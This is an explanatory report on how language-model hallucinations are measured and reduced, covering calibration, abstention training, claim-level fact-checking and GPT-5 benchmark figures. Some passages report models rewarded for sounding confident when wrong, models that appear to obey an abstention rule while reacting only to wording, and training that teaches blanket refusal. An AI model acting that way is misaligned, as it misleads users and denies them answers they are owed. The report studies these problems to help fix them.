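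That argument is about raters, but studies have also tested reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. When the right answer expressed uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. An earlier study, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), attached confidence scores to answers and found that all the reward models it tested favored answers with high confidence scores. A chat model trained against such a reward model can earn more reward by sounding sure, whether or not it is right.

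Developers can reduce this bias. *One Bias After Another* describes a correction that made reward models more favorable to uncertainty, especially when they would otherwise have chosen the wrong answer. The reward models behind ChatGPT and Claude are private, so outsiders cannot check how strongly they favor confidence.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The previous section described how GPT-4 lost calibration on multiple-choice questions during reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examined open-ended questions, for which a model's confidence can be measured by sampling many answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and calculating the largest group's share. By a measure of this kind, base models were well calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration,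 and so did reasoning before answering. According to the paper, a base model is calibrated when it can easily predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. That is harder if the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet done.

The overconfidence that preference training adds may be easy to correct. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It measured overconfidence as the average probability a model gives to its chosen option, minus its accuracy. During preference training, overconfidence rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme by the same rule, removed nearly all of the increase. The models also remained about as good at giving higher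 probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones.

Users usually see a chat model's words rather than its probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the confidence a model states in words is better calibrated than its internal probabilities, though often still too high. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that post-trained models are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. That paper attributes the loss of calibration to developers, who generally don't measure calibration.

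### The rise in errors in o3 and o4-mini

According to their system card, OpenAI's April 2025 reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, made more factual errors than their predecessor on PersonQA, a test of questions about people.

| Model | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 (older) | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI said o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more true and more false ones. It attributed o4-mini's result to the model's small size, since smaller models know less about the world. It also said the cause of the difference between o1 and o3 needed more research.

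If the percentages are shares of all questions, o3 answered 92 of every 100 questions and o1 answered 63. That is 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones for o3. Its accuracy score is therefore 12 points higher, but its score would be 5 points lower than o1's if each wrong answer lost a point. The figures fit OpenAI's explanation, but they do not show why o3 answered more often.

The rise did not last. OpenAI reported that, on prompts from real ChatGPT use with browsing on, the share of incorrect claims fell from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, which it released that August. This was a different test from PersonQA, but it shows that newer reasoning models don't always make more errors.

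### Experiments with error penalties

The simplest way to use the threshold rule is to put it in the prompt, but this often fails. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering even when the stated penalty for an error was much larger than the possible reward. Their stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, but they did not use it to decide whether to answer.

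Moon found that a model can also appear to follow the rule when it does not. At a threshold of 0.75, open models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording and not to the threshold.

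Penalizing wrong answers in training can teach a model to abstain on everything. *KARL* found this with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, the model's attempts at a hard question often include wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. The abstentions then get the highest reward, so the model may stop answering before it learns which questions it can get right. Once all its attempts are abstentions, they all get the same reward, and it has nothing more to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures mathematically and presents them as a caveat to OpenAI's proposal.

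It is harder still to train a single model that adjusts to any stated threshold. An earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used the t/(1 − t) penalty, but the model's error rate barely responded to the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO compares several answers to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation.

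Suppose a group of eight answers has six abstentions and two wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, the training signal is +0.58 for each abstention and −1.73 for each wrong answer. A penalty of 9 gives the same signals, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Most groups in training had only one or two distinct rewards, so the model got almost no information about the threshold.

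He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, because very large penalties made training unstable. With these changes, raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention in a 4-billion-parameter model from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% requested.

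Results for a larger model (30 billion parameters) varied greatly by subject. The table compares ordinary right-or-wrong training with the new method. The shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. The score uses the scaled-down form of the penalty, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

| Test | Accuracy when it must answer (new method) | Average shortfall | Average score |
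| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 66.6% | 3.8 → 0.9 points | 0.222 → 0.258 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 27.3% | 22.1 → 0.0 points | −0.169 → 0.091 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (obscure facts) | 8.3% | 37.2 → 36.8 points | −0.309 → −0.132 |

In mathematics, the model learned to skip problems it would get wrong. On obscure facts, the score improved because training prevented many wrong answers, but the answers the model still gave were almost as unreliable as before. Even a model that was never right would have an average shortfall of only 45 points. He and colleagues suggest that errors on questions about obscure facts more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model less to distinguish. These are the questions where abstaining matters most for factual accuracy.

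Moon tried a simpler approach, fine-tuning one 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,300 trivia questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model should have answered more questions at lower thresholds, but it answered only 17% at 0.3, which it had not trained on, compared with 31% at 0.5. Training on four thresholds fixed this. The original version's caution was also fragile. At a threshold of 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered from about 1% to more than 93%. The same method worked better on another model, which scored higher at 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading ones, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong in training than of what the large companies can achieve.

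### Why long answers are harder

All these results are for questions with a single answer. In a long answer, one claim may be almost certain and the next a guess, and the model can leave out a doubtful claim without declining the whole request. OpenAI's 2025 paper counts a flawed response as a single error, but acknowledges that counting degrees of error would be natural for long answers.

How many claims the model should make depends on whether the threshold of 0.75 applies to each claim or to the whole answer. Suppose the model can make ten claims about a person, each with a 95% chance of being true, and their errors are independent. If the threshold applies to each claim, the model should include all ten. If the threshold applies to the whole answer, the model should include at most five, because the chance that all are true is 77% for five claims but only 74% for six.

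Scoring each claim separately creates a different incentive, to pad answers with obvious facts. At a threshold of 0.75, each additional claim that is 99% certain adds an expected 0.96 points, whether or not the user needs it, so a model could offset a serious error with enough of them. A workable score would have to account for each claim's importance and relevance, which are much harder to grade than a SimpleQA answer.

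Omission is also harder to judge than abstention. If a model leaves a drug's interactions out of a long answer, the reader may assume there are none. Saying "I'm not sure about interactions" is more useful, but the result would be the same under a score that only counts true and false claims. The model can also be less specific, such as by saying someone was born "sometime in autumn" rather than on September 30. The vaguer claim is more likely to be true but less informative, and the threshold rule doesn't account for that tradeoff.

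Claims in a long answer also depend on each other. If a model writing a biography confuses two people with the same name, most of the details may be wrong as a result. A single reward for the whole answer does not indicate which claim caused the problem.

### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that nobody can say what the threshold should be, because a wrong guess about an acronym matters less than a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 50% and 99%. OpenAI replies that a test doesn't need the ideal threshold, because even an arbitrary one is fair if the question states it, and a test can use several.

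This works for tests, but it doesn't settle how a chat model should behave in ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely specify a threshold. A company could set one in the model's instructions, or train the model to judge the stakes itself, but then the company has to make the choice that the stated threshold was supposed to avoid.

Another objection is that users dislike hedging and refusals. Evidence from reward models supports this only indirectly, and a rater comparing two answers doesn't suffer the consequences of a false one. Still, a model that is free to decline will sometimes withhold a right answer. In the SimpleQA rerun, GPT-5-mini gave 5.8 fewer right answers and 55.9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions when it was free to abstain than when it had to guess. Most users would probably accept that trade, but it would be less attractive on easier questions,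 where more of the withheld answers would be right. A model can also give its best guess and say that it is unsure, which a score with only three outcomes (right, wrong or abstained) does not capture.

The proposal would also require changes to almost every major benchmark. OpenAI accepts this, and argues that a few new hallucination tests cannot outweigh hundreds that reward guessing. It proposes keeping the existing questions and changing only the instructions and scoring, which takes much less work than building new tests. Leaderboard operators would still have to agree, and scores under the new rules would not be comparable with old ones.

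Developers do not have to wait for benchmarks to give credit for abstaining. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini a month before it published the proposal, when most leading benchmarks still gave no such credit. It did so even though the model scored slightly lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. A company that measures errors separately can choose to accept a lower accuracy score despite the incentive to guess.

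## How errors in a long answer are counted

SimpleQA checks whether each answer matches an answer key. A biography or an explanation of a disease doesn't have one, and it may mix dozens of true and false statements. To measure errors in such answers, researchers break each answer into claims, check every claim against a source, and combine the results into a score.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established this method with biographies in *FActScore*. They had three systems write about 183 people and paid freelancers to check each claim against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported claims, so a single verdict per sentence would have lost a lot of information. The share of supported claims was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

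Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography. In 2024, Wei and colleagues released LongFact, a set of prompts written by GPT-4 on 38 topics, along with SAFE, a checker that uses a language model and Google Search instead of people. Most later methods modify FActScore or SAFE. The full procedure is to split the answer into claims, make each claim understandable on its own, discard those that cannot be checked, find evidence, judge each remaining claim, and calculate a score. A mistake at any step can change the final figure.

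### Splitting the answer into claims

The main choice is how finely to split the answer. Min and colleagues used short statements with one piece of information each. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes the instructions for the model that lists claims. In an example there, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims, including one that he is a politician and another that he is an attorney.

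Suppose an answer states that a lighthouse is a granite tower, that Thomas Reed built it in 1871, and that it switched to electric light in 1924. Only the second date is wrong. The error rate is 100% if the whole statement counts as one claim, but 25% if it counts as four (the material, the builder and the two dates).

Splitting an answer into claims too finely can also count one mistake several times. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) shows how SAFE split a sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. If the house were not a museum, the last three claims would all be false.

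The number of claims varies greatly with the method used to split the text. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, ran several splitters on the same six sets of texts. One Llama model produced an average of 22.9 claims per text with FActScore's instructions and 8.3 with instructions from VeriScore, the method from Song and colleagues. A third method, DyDecomp, produced 1.7. Magomere and colleagues also trained their own splitter, partly on whether its claims led the checker to the right verdict, and it averaged 8.1. Error rates per claim can therefore be compared only if they come from the same splitter.

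Some statements lose meaning when split into separate claims. An example from Song and colleagues is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether one solidified the other.

### Making each claim understandable on its own

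No one can check the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" without knowing who "his" refers to. FActScore's extraction left such pronouns in place. SAFE added a step that rewrites vague references, while VeriScore shows the extracting model up to three sentences before and one after the sentence it is working on.

Extracted claims lack a necessary condition more often than they contain an unclear reference. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer about what would happen to the price of gold if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. SAFE extracted the claim that the price could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the condition. Human annotators judged 12.7% of 451 claims extracted by SAFE to be incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims lacked a condition, and 38% had an unclear reference. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer, such as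 a statement that one event caused another.

VeriFact has three language models look for incomplete and missing claims, then repairs them. In a test on answers chosen because they had many such problems, 22.5% of VeriFact's claims were incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's. Poor extraction can make a model look more accurate than it is. When people completed the incomplete claims, 24.9% received a different verdict, and the changes mostly reduced the number of supported claims and increased the number of contradicted ones.

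OpenAI deals with this problem at the judging step. It gives its grader the original answer along with the extracted claims, and instructs it not to count an error if the evidence contradicts a claim but not the answer itself.

### Discarding what cannot be checked

Long answers also contain advice, opinions, comparisons and fiction. SAFE extracted claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". The model loses credit if the checker finds no evidence for the first, even though it was never a factual claim, and gains credit for a triviality if the checker confirms the second. SAFE has a filter for irrelevant claims, but Song and colleagues found that the filter also removed checkable ones.

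VeriScore extracts only claims about an event or state that someone could verify. In 360 comparisons, human raters preferred its lists to SAFE's 93% of the time. (The instructions asked them to choose the list with the least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore aims for.)

How irrelevant claims are counted can change a score substantially. Min and colleagues labeled some claims irrelevant to the biography but, judging by their published percentages, still counted them against the model. Leaving them out would raise ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to about 65%, and PerplexityAI's from 71.5% to about 85%. PerplexityAI gains more because it often copied irrelevant text from its search results.

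OpenAI instructs the grader to list only factual claims about the real world that are relevant to the prompt, and to count repeated claims once. When the tested model had no web access, the grader also ignores statements such as "no reliable information is available online about this person", even if they are false.

### Finding evidence and judging the claim

A checker needs a source to compare each claim with. Min and colleagues chose Wikipedia and asked whether it supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. They examined 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI. Seven were marked unsupported mainly because Wikipedia did not mention something it would be expected to mention if it were true. In three more, the annotator had made a mistake.

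Web search covers more subjects but often doesn't show whether a claim is true. VeriScore uses each claim as a search query and reads up to ten result snippets. When people used such snippets to judge 320 claims, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. For example, the automatic checker could not support the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, because no result mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the period.

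VeriScore combines contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category. In that sample, 45% of claims were unsupported, but the share that was false could be anywhere from about 3% to 45%. OpenAI's grader for public benchmarks instead marks each claim true, false or unsure. OpenAI does not state in the system card whether it includes unsure claims in the total when it calculates the error rate.

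*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer checker that checks most sentences without splitting them. It maps the people, things and dates in a sentence and the connections between them. If the map is small and connected, it checks the whole sentence at once. Otherwise it checks each connection separately, then writes new claims and runs new searches for those it could not resolve. It averages 21 searches per answer, compared with 34 for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE.

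The second search matters more than the amount of evidence in the first. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and ten search results, a version of ElementCheck without the second search caught only 16% of unsupported sentences. Giving it 20 results reduced that share to 11%, possibly because the extra text was mostly noise. Keeping ten results and adding the second search raised the share from 16% to 52%.

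### Agreement between checkers and people

People mostly agree on these judgments. In the FActScore study, two annotators gave the same verdict on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system that wrote them. In the VeriScore study, all three annotators agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they all judged.

Automatic checkers do less well. Wang, Du and colleagues compared several of them with human labels on 5,020 sentences from 380 long answers and on two scientific datasets. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported sentences a checker accepts and the share of unsupported sentences it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

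| Checker, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge | Average balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| SAFE | 53.5% |
| FastFact | 59.1% |
| VeriScore | 64.5% |
| ElementCheck | 64.8% |

ElementCheck with a large Qwen model had the highest average of any combination of checker and judge, at 70.4%. These scores leave out sentences on which a checker gave no verdict. On 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and FastFact all covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally good at separating supported from unsupported sentences (73.8% and 74.4%), but ElementCheck was better at telling contradicted sentences from inconclusive ones.

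Ordinary accuracy would make the results look much better. The version of ElementCheck that caught only 16% of unsupported sentences still judged 79% of all sentences correctly. But about 80% of the sentences were supported, so a checker that accepted every sentence would have done just as well.

A checker that is often wrong about single claims can still estimate a model's overall score well. The best automatic version of FActScore for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, because it wrongly accepted about as many claims as it wrongly rejected. As the checker, ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims but tended to accept false ones, so its overall estimates could be worse. The two kinds of mistake cancel out more easily when about half of all claims are unsupported, as they were for the models of 2023. When only 1% of claims are false, they cancel less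 easily because a checker has far more true claims to wrongly reject than false ones to wrongly accept.

### From verdicts to a score

FActScore measures precision. It calculates the share of supported claims in each answer, then averages these shares over the questions the model answered. Every claim has equal weight, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong cause of death.

Measuring precision alone favors short answers. A model can score higher by including only the facts it is most likely to get right, and later claims in an answer tend to be less accurate. Min and colleagues found this drop in accuracy in all three systems. They suggest that writers put widely known facts like nationality and profession first, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

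LongFact's metric, F1@K, adds a measure of recall, meaning how much of the desired information the answer contains. If an answer makes C claims and S of them are supported, then

- precision: P = S/C
- recall: R = S/K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S is 0

K is the number of supported claims that an answer needs for full recall. Suppose two models answer the same question about a lighthouse. One makes five claims, all true, and the other makes 40, of which 36 are true.

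| | Short answer | Long answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True claims | 5 of 5 | 36 of 40 |
| Precision | 100% | 90% |
| Recall if K is 30 | 17% | 100% |
| F1@K if K is 30 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| F1@K if K is 5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The short answer scores higher on precision, but whether it also scores higher on F1@K depends on K. A user who asked only when the lighthouse opened may want fewer than five claims.

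The claim-level error rate can also be calculated in different ways. Pooling the claims from both answers gives 8.9%, because four of the 45 are false. Averaging the two answers' own error rates, 0% and 10%, gives 5%. FActScore uses the second method, which gives a claim in a short answer more weight than one in a long answer.

Real models' answers differ in length as much as these invented ones. In the FActScore study, the 7-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both had a precision of about 40%, but Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna made 46. Song and colleagues found that an older version of GPT-3.5 wrote 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0 on VeriScore, while a newer version wrote 8.6 sentences and scored 43.5. They attribute the lower score to the shorter answers.

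VeriScore sets K for each group of prompts to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested, which was 32 for LongFact and 11 for ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the grader, but sets K to the median number of supported claims. Under either rule, a model's score depends on which other models are tested. Adding several models that write long answers raises K and lowers the scores of models that write short ones.

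A fixed K also doesn't reflect what the question asks. Liu and colleagues therefore built FactRBench, which has a list of reference facts for each of 1,096 prompts. One prompt asks why English is not the official language of the United States. (The prompt predates the March 2025 executive order that made English official.) A Llama model replied that English is widely spoken but has no official status at the federal level, without explaining why. The reply's precision was 100% and its recall was 34%.

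But measured recall depends heavily on the source of the reference facts. GPT-4o's recall was 77% on prompts where the facts came from four language models, including GPT-4o itself, and 17% on prompts where they came from people's answers on Reddit.

F1@K also gives a refusal the same score, 0, as an answer in which every claim is false. It therefore shares a flaw with the benchmarks in the previous section, because guessing never scores worse than refusing. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, so a model can improve its score by declining difficult questions. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the share of refusals and the number of claims per answer alongside the score.

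Some checkers use a stricter rule. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes one that compares an answer with a supplied document and flags the whole answer if the evidence against any one claim outweighs the evidence for it. This suits an auditor who would reject a summary over a single false statement, but long answers have more chances to be flagged because they contain more claims.

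### How small error rates add up

If each claim has a probability p of being false, and errors are independent, then the probability that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 30 claims and an error rate of 1%, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

| Claim-level error rate | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
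| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

Errors in real answers are not independent, as in the earlier example of a biography that confuses two people. Suppose the 30 claims come in ten groups of three, and each group has a 1% chance of being entirely false and is otherwise entirely true. The claim-level error rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one error in the answer falls from 26% to 10%. If all 30 claims were true or false together, that chance would be 1%. At the other extreme, if no answer ever had more than one false claim, 30% of answers would contain an error.

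If each answer contains 30 claims, a claim-level error rate of 1% could mean that anywhere from 1% to 30% of answers contain an error, depending on how concentrated the errors are. Readers therefore need both the share of claims that are false and the share of answers with at least one false claim. When errors are concentrated in a few answers, an improvement can change one rate much more than the other. For example, preventing a model from mistaking one person for another might remove many false claims but fix only a few answers.

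### GPT-5 on real ChatGPT prompts

OpenAI tested GPT-5 with browsing on, using prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access checked the answers for major and minor factual errors. The claim-level rate includes both kinds of error, while the response-level rate counts only answers with at least one major error. The last column is based on the assumption that the claim-level rate is calculated by pooling the claims from all answers.

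| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Implied false claims per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |

The share of claims that were false was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of answers with a major error was 78% lower. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the same measures fell by 26% and 44%. Shorter answers explain little of gpt-5-thinking's improvement, since it made about 70% fewer false claims per answer than o3 but only 6% fewer correct ones. gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, so more of its improvement could have come from leaving things out.

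Neither error rate can be calculated from the other. If every o3 answer had 8.8 claims and errors were independent, about 70% of answers would contain an error. OpenAI found a major error in 22% of answers. The gap could mean that most errors were minor, that they clustered in the same answers, or that a few long answers contained many of them. OpenAI's figures do not show which explanation is right, so they do not show how many answers were free of errors.

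To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted. Their verdicts matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. The company concluded that it could rely on the grader.

That reading is plausible, because a model can run a search for every claim, while a person may accept one that sounds right. But OpenAI does not report how many disagreements it inspected or how often the grader was right. The 75% agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which claims were in the sample. If the only verdicts were true and false, and the grader marked more claims false than the people did, it must have marked at least 12.5% of the sample false to disagree with them on 25%, and more if both marked any of the same claims false. The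 sample therefore probably contained a larger share of suspected errors than ordinary answers do, so the agreement rate on ordinary claims could be quite different.

The absolute rates also depend on the test. According to the news site AIgazine, OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.2 reported that GPT-5 Thinking made errors in 1.1% of claims and major errors in 7.3% of answers. The claim-level rate was about a quarter of the original 4.5%, while the response-level rate was about 50% higher than the original 4.8%. A change in the prompts, the grader or the model's settings could have caused these differences. Readers therefore can't reliably measure improvement by comparing an old model's rate from one system card with a new model's rate from another.

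### GPT-5 on LongFact and FActScore

OpenAI also ran the GPT-5 models on three public sets of prompts. LongFact-Concepts covers broad ideas, LongFact-Objects covers specific things such as people or places, and FActScore consists of requests for biographies. For this test, the grader was o3, which listed the claims in an answer and then checked them in groups of ten, with up to three web searches per claim.

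The rates below are the share of claims that were false. They come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Each cell shows the rate with browsing on, then off. OpenAI tested the last two models only with browsing off.

| Model | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.7% / 1.1% | 0.8% / 1.4% | 1.0% / 3.7% |
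| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.6% / 0.9% | 0.8% / 1.8% | 1.0% / 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% / 0.9% | 1.9% / 3.1% | 2.1% / 7.8% |
| o3 | 4.5% / 5.9% | 5.1% / 7.9% | 5.7% / 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% / 2.3% | 4.1% / 9.6% | 5.1% / 37.7% |
| gpt-5-main | – / 0.8% | – / 1.3% | – / 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | – / 0.9% | – / 1.1% | – / 5.6% |

OpenAI's main conclusion, that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer factual errors than o3, holds in all six comparisons. However, o3 was a weak baseline. With browsing off, the older GPT-4o had a lower error rate than gpt-5-thinking on both LongFact sets. *Nature* pointed this out for the questions about objects, in a passage that Human Progress quoted. GPT-4o also did better than its successor, gpt-5-main, on two of the three sets. Much of the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking therefore reversed the rise in errors that came with the earlier reasoning models.

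The charts do not show how many claims each model made, so GPT-4o may have done well by writing shorter or more general answers. They also cannot show whether the GPT-5 models became more accurate or more selective about which claims they made.

Browsing helped most with biographies. It lowered gpt-5-thinking's error rate from 3.7% to 1.0% on FActScore, but only from 1.1% to 0.7% on LongFact-Concepts. A model is more likely to have learned a broad concept than the details of a little-known person's life. In the original FActScore study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

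The error rates for biographies, 42% for ChatGPT in 2023 and 5.6% for GPT-4o, are not comparable. Min and colleagues counted a claim as an error if Wikipedia did not support it, while OpenAI's grader could search the whole web and put uncertain claims in a separate category.

### How grader mistakes distort a comparison

Suppose a grader catches a share s of false claims and wrongly marks a share f of true claims as false. If the real error rate is e, the measured rate is

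m = s × e + f × (1 − e)

A grader might catch 80% of false claims and wrongly mark 3% of true ones as false. If a model's real error rate is 2%, the measured rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.03 × 98%, or 4.5%. If a new model halves the real rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to 3.8%. The 50% reduction looks like a 17% reduction because most of the measured errors in both results are true claims that the grader rejected.

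If s and f are known, the formula can be reversed to recover the real rate:

e = (m − f)/(s − f)

The real relative reduction is then (m_old − m_new)/(m_old − f), where f is the share of true claims the grader rejects. The share of errors it catches cancels out, provided it is the same for both models. In the example, the real reduction is 30% if f is 2%, 50% if f is 3%, and 74% if f is 3.5%.

The low rates in OpenAI's public tests limit how large this problem could have been there. As long as the grader is more likely to reject a false claim than a true one, f, the share of true claims it rejects, cannot be higher than the measured error rate. The measured rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini on LongFact-Concepts was 0.6%, so the grader, o3, can have rejected at most 0.6% of that model's true claims. It could still have missed many errors. On production traffic, where the lowest measured rate was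 4.5%, f could be much higher, and the real reductions could be larger than those OpenAI reported.

Missed errors can bias the comparison in the new model's favor if its errors are harder to detect than the old model's. Suppose both models have a real error rate of 2%, and the grader never rejects a true claim. If the grader catches 80% of the old model's errors but only 60% of the new model's, the measured rate falls by 25%, from 1.6% to 1.2%, even though the real rate is unchanged.

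Measured grader error rates can be far higher than those in the first example. In the ElementCheck tests, GPT-5.1 caught 80% of unsupported sentences but also rejected 33% of supported ones. At those rates, if the true share of unsupported sentences fell from 2% to 1%, the measured share would fall only from 33.9% to 33.5%. A grader that catches 80% of errors can therefore still be unreliable. The tests graded whole sentences and counted inconclusive evidence as unsupported, so these rates do not carry over directly to OpenAI's graders.

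Correcting for grader mistakes requires people to check a large sample of claims carefully. If 1% of claims are false, 1,000 random claims contain only about ten false ones. A grader that catches eight of them could have an actual catch rate from about 44% to 97%. If the grader also wrongly rejects 3% of the true claims in the sample, its actual rate of wrong rejections could be between about 2% and 4%. Within that range, the measured fall from 4.5% to 3.8% could mean that errors really fell by 30% or that the new model makes no errors at all.

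## Ways to lower the error rate, and what each costs

Developers usually try web search first, because they can add it to an existing model and it supplies facts the model never learned. Letting the model reason longer is also easy if it already has that ability. Changing what training rewards takes more work, and checking each draft before sending it delays every answer.

### Web search

A model with search can copy a date from a web page instead of recalling it. This works very well for short questions with well-documented answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5-thinking with search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA questions right. About 3% of the test's questions probably contain errors, so there is little room to improve on this test.

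Search also helps with long answers, as GPT-5's results on biographies showed. But a long answer can contain dozens of claims, and the model may look up only some of them. Each search also delays the answer, and the operator pays for the search and for the extra text the model reads.

### HalluHard, a test of cited answers

Fan, Delsad and colleagues built HalluHard because they considered tests like SimpleQA and LongFact too easy for current models. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from papers with 5 to 30.

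Another language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

For law, medicine and research, the grader checks up to five claims from each answer:

1. It extracts each claim together with the source cited for it.
2. It searches for evidence in up to five rounds, and stops when a language model decides that the evidence is sufficient.
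3. It opens promising pages in full, including PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages. (SAFE reads only the short excerpts that a search engine returns.)
4. It decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. The claim fails if the answer to either question is no.

In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but the claim is wrong because SimpleQA's questions were meant to have answers that do not change over time.

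Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader reads the whole answer instead. It flags the answer if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist, such as a "read_jsonl" function in pandas, a data library.

The table shows failure rates for some of the 17 configurations that Fan, Delsad and colleagues tested. For coding, the figure is the share of answers with at least one invented element. For the other fields, it is the share of checked claims that failed.

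| Model | Average | Coding | Medicine | Research | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% |
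| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | 77.1% | 59.2% | 90.9% | 90.7% | 67.7% |

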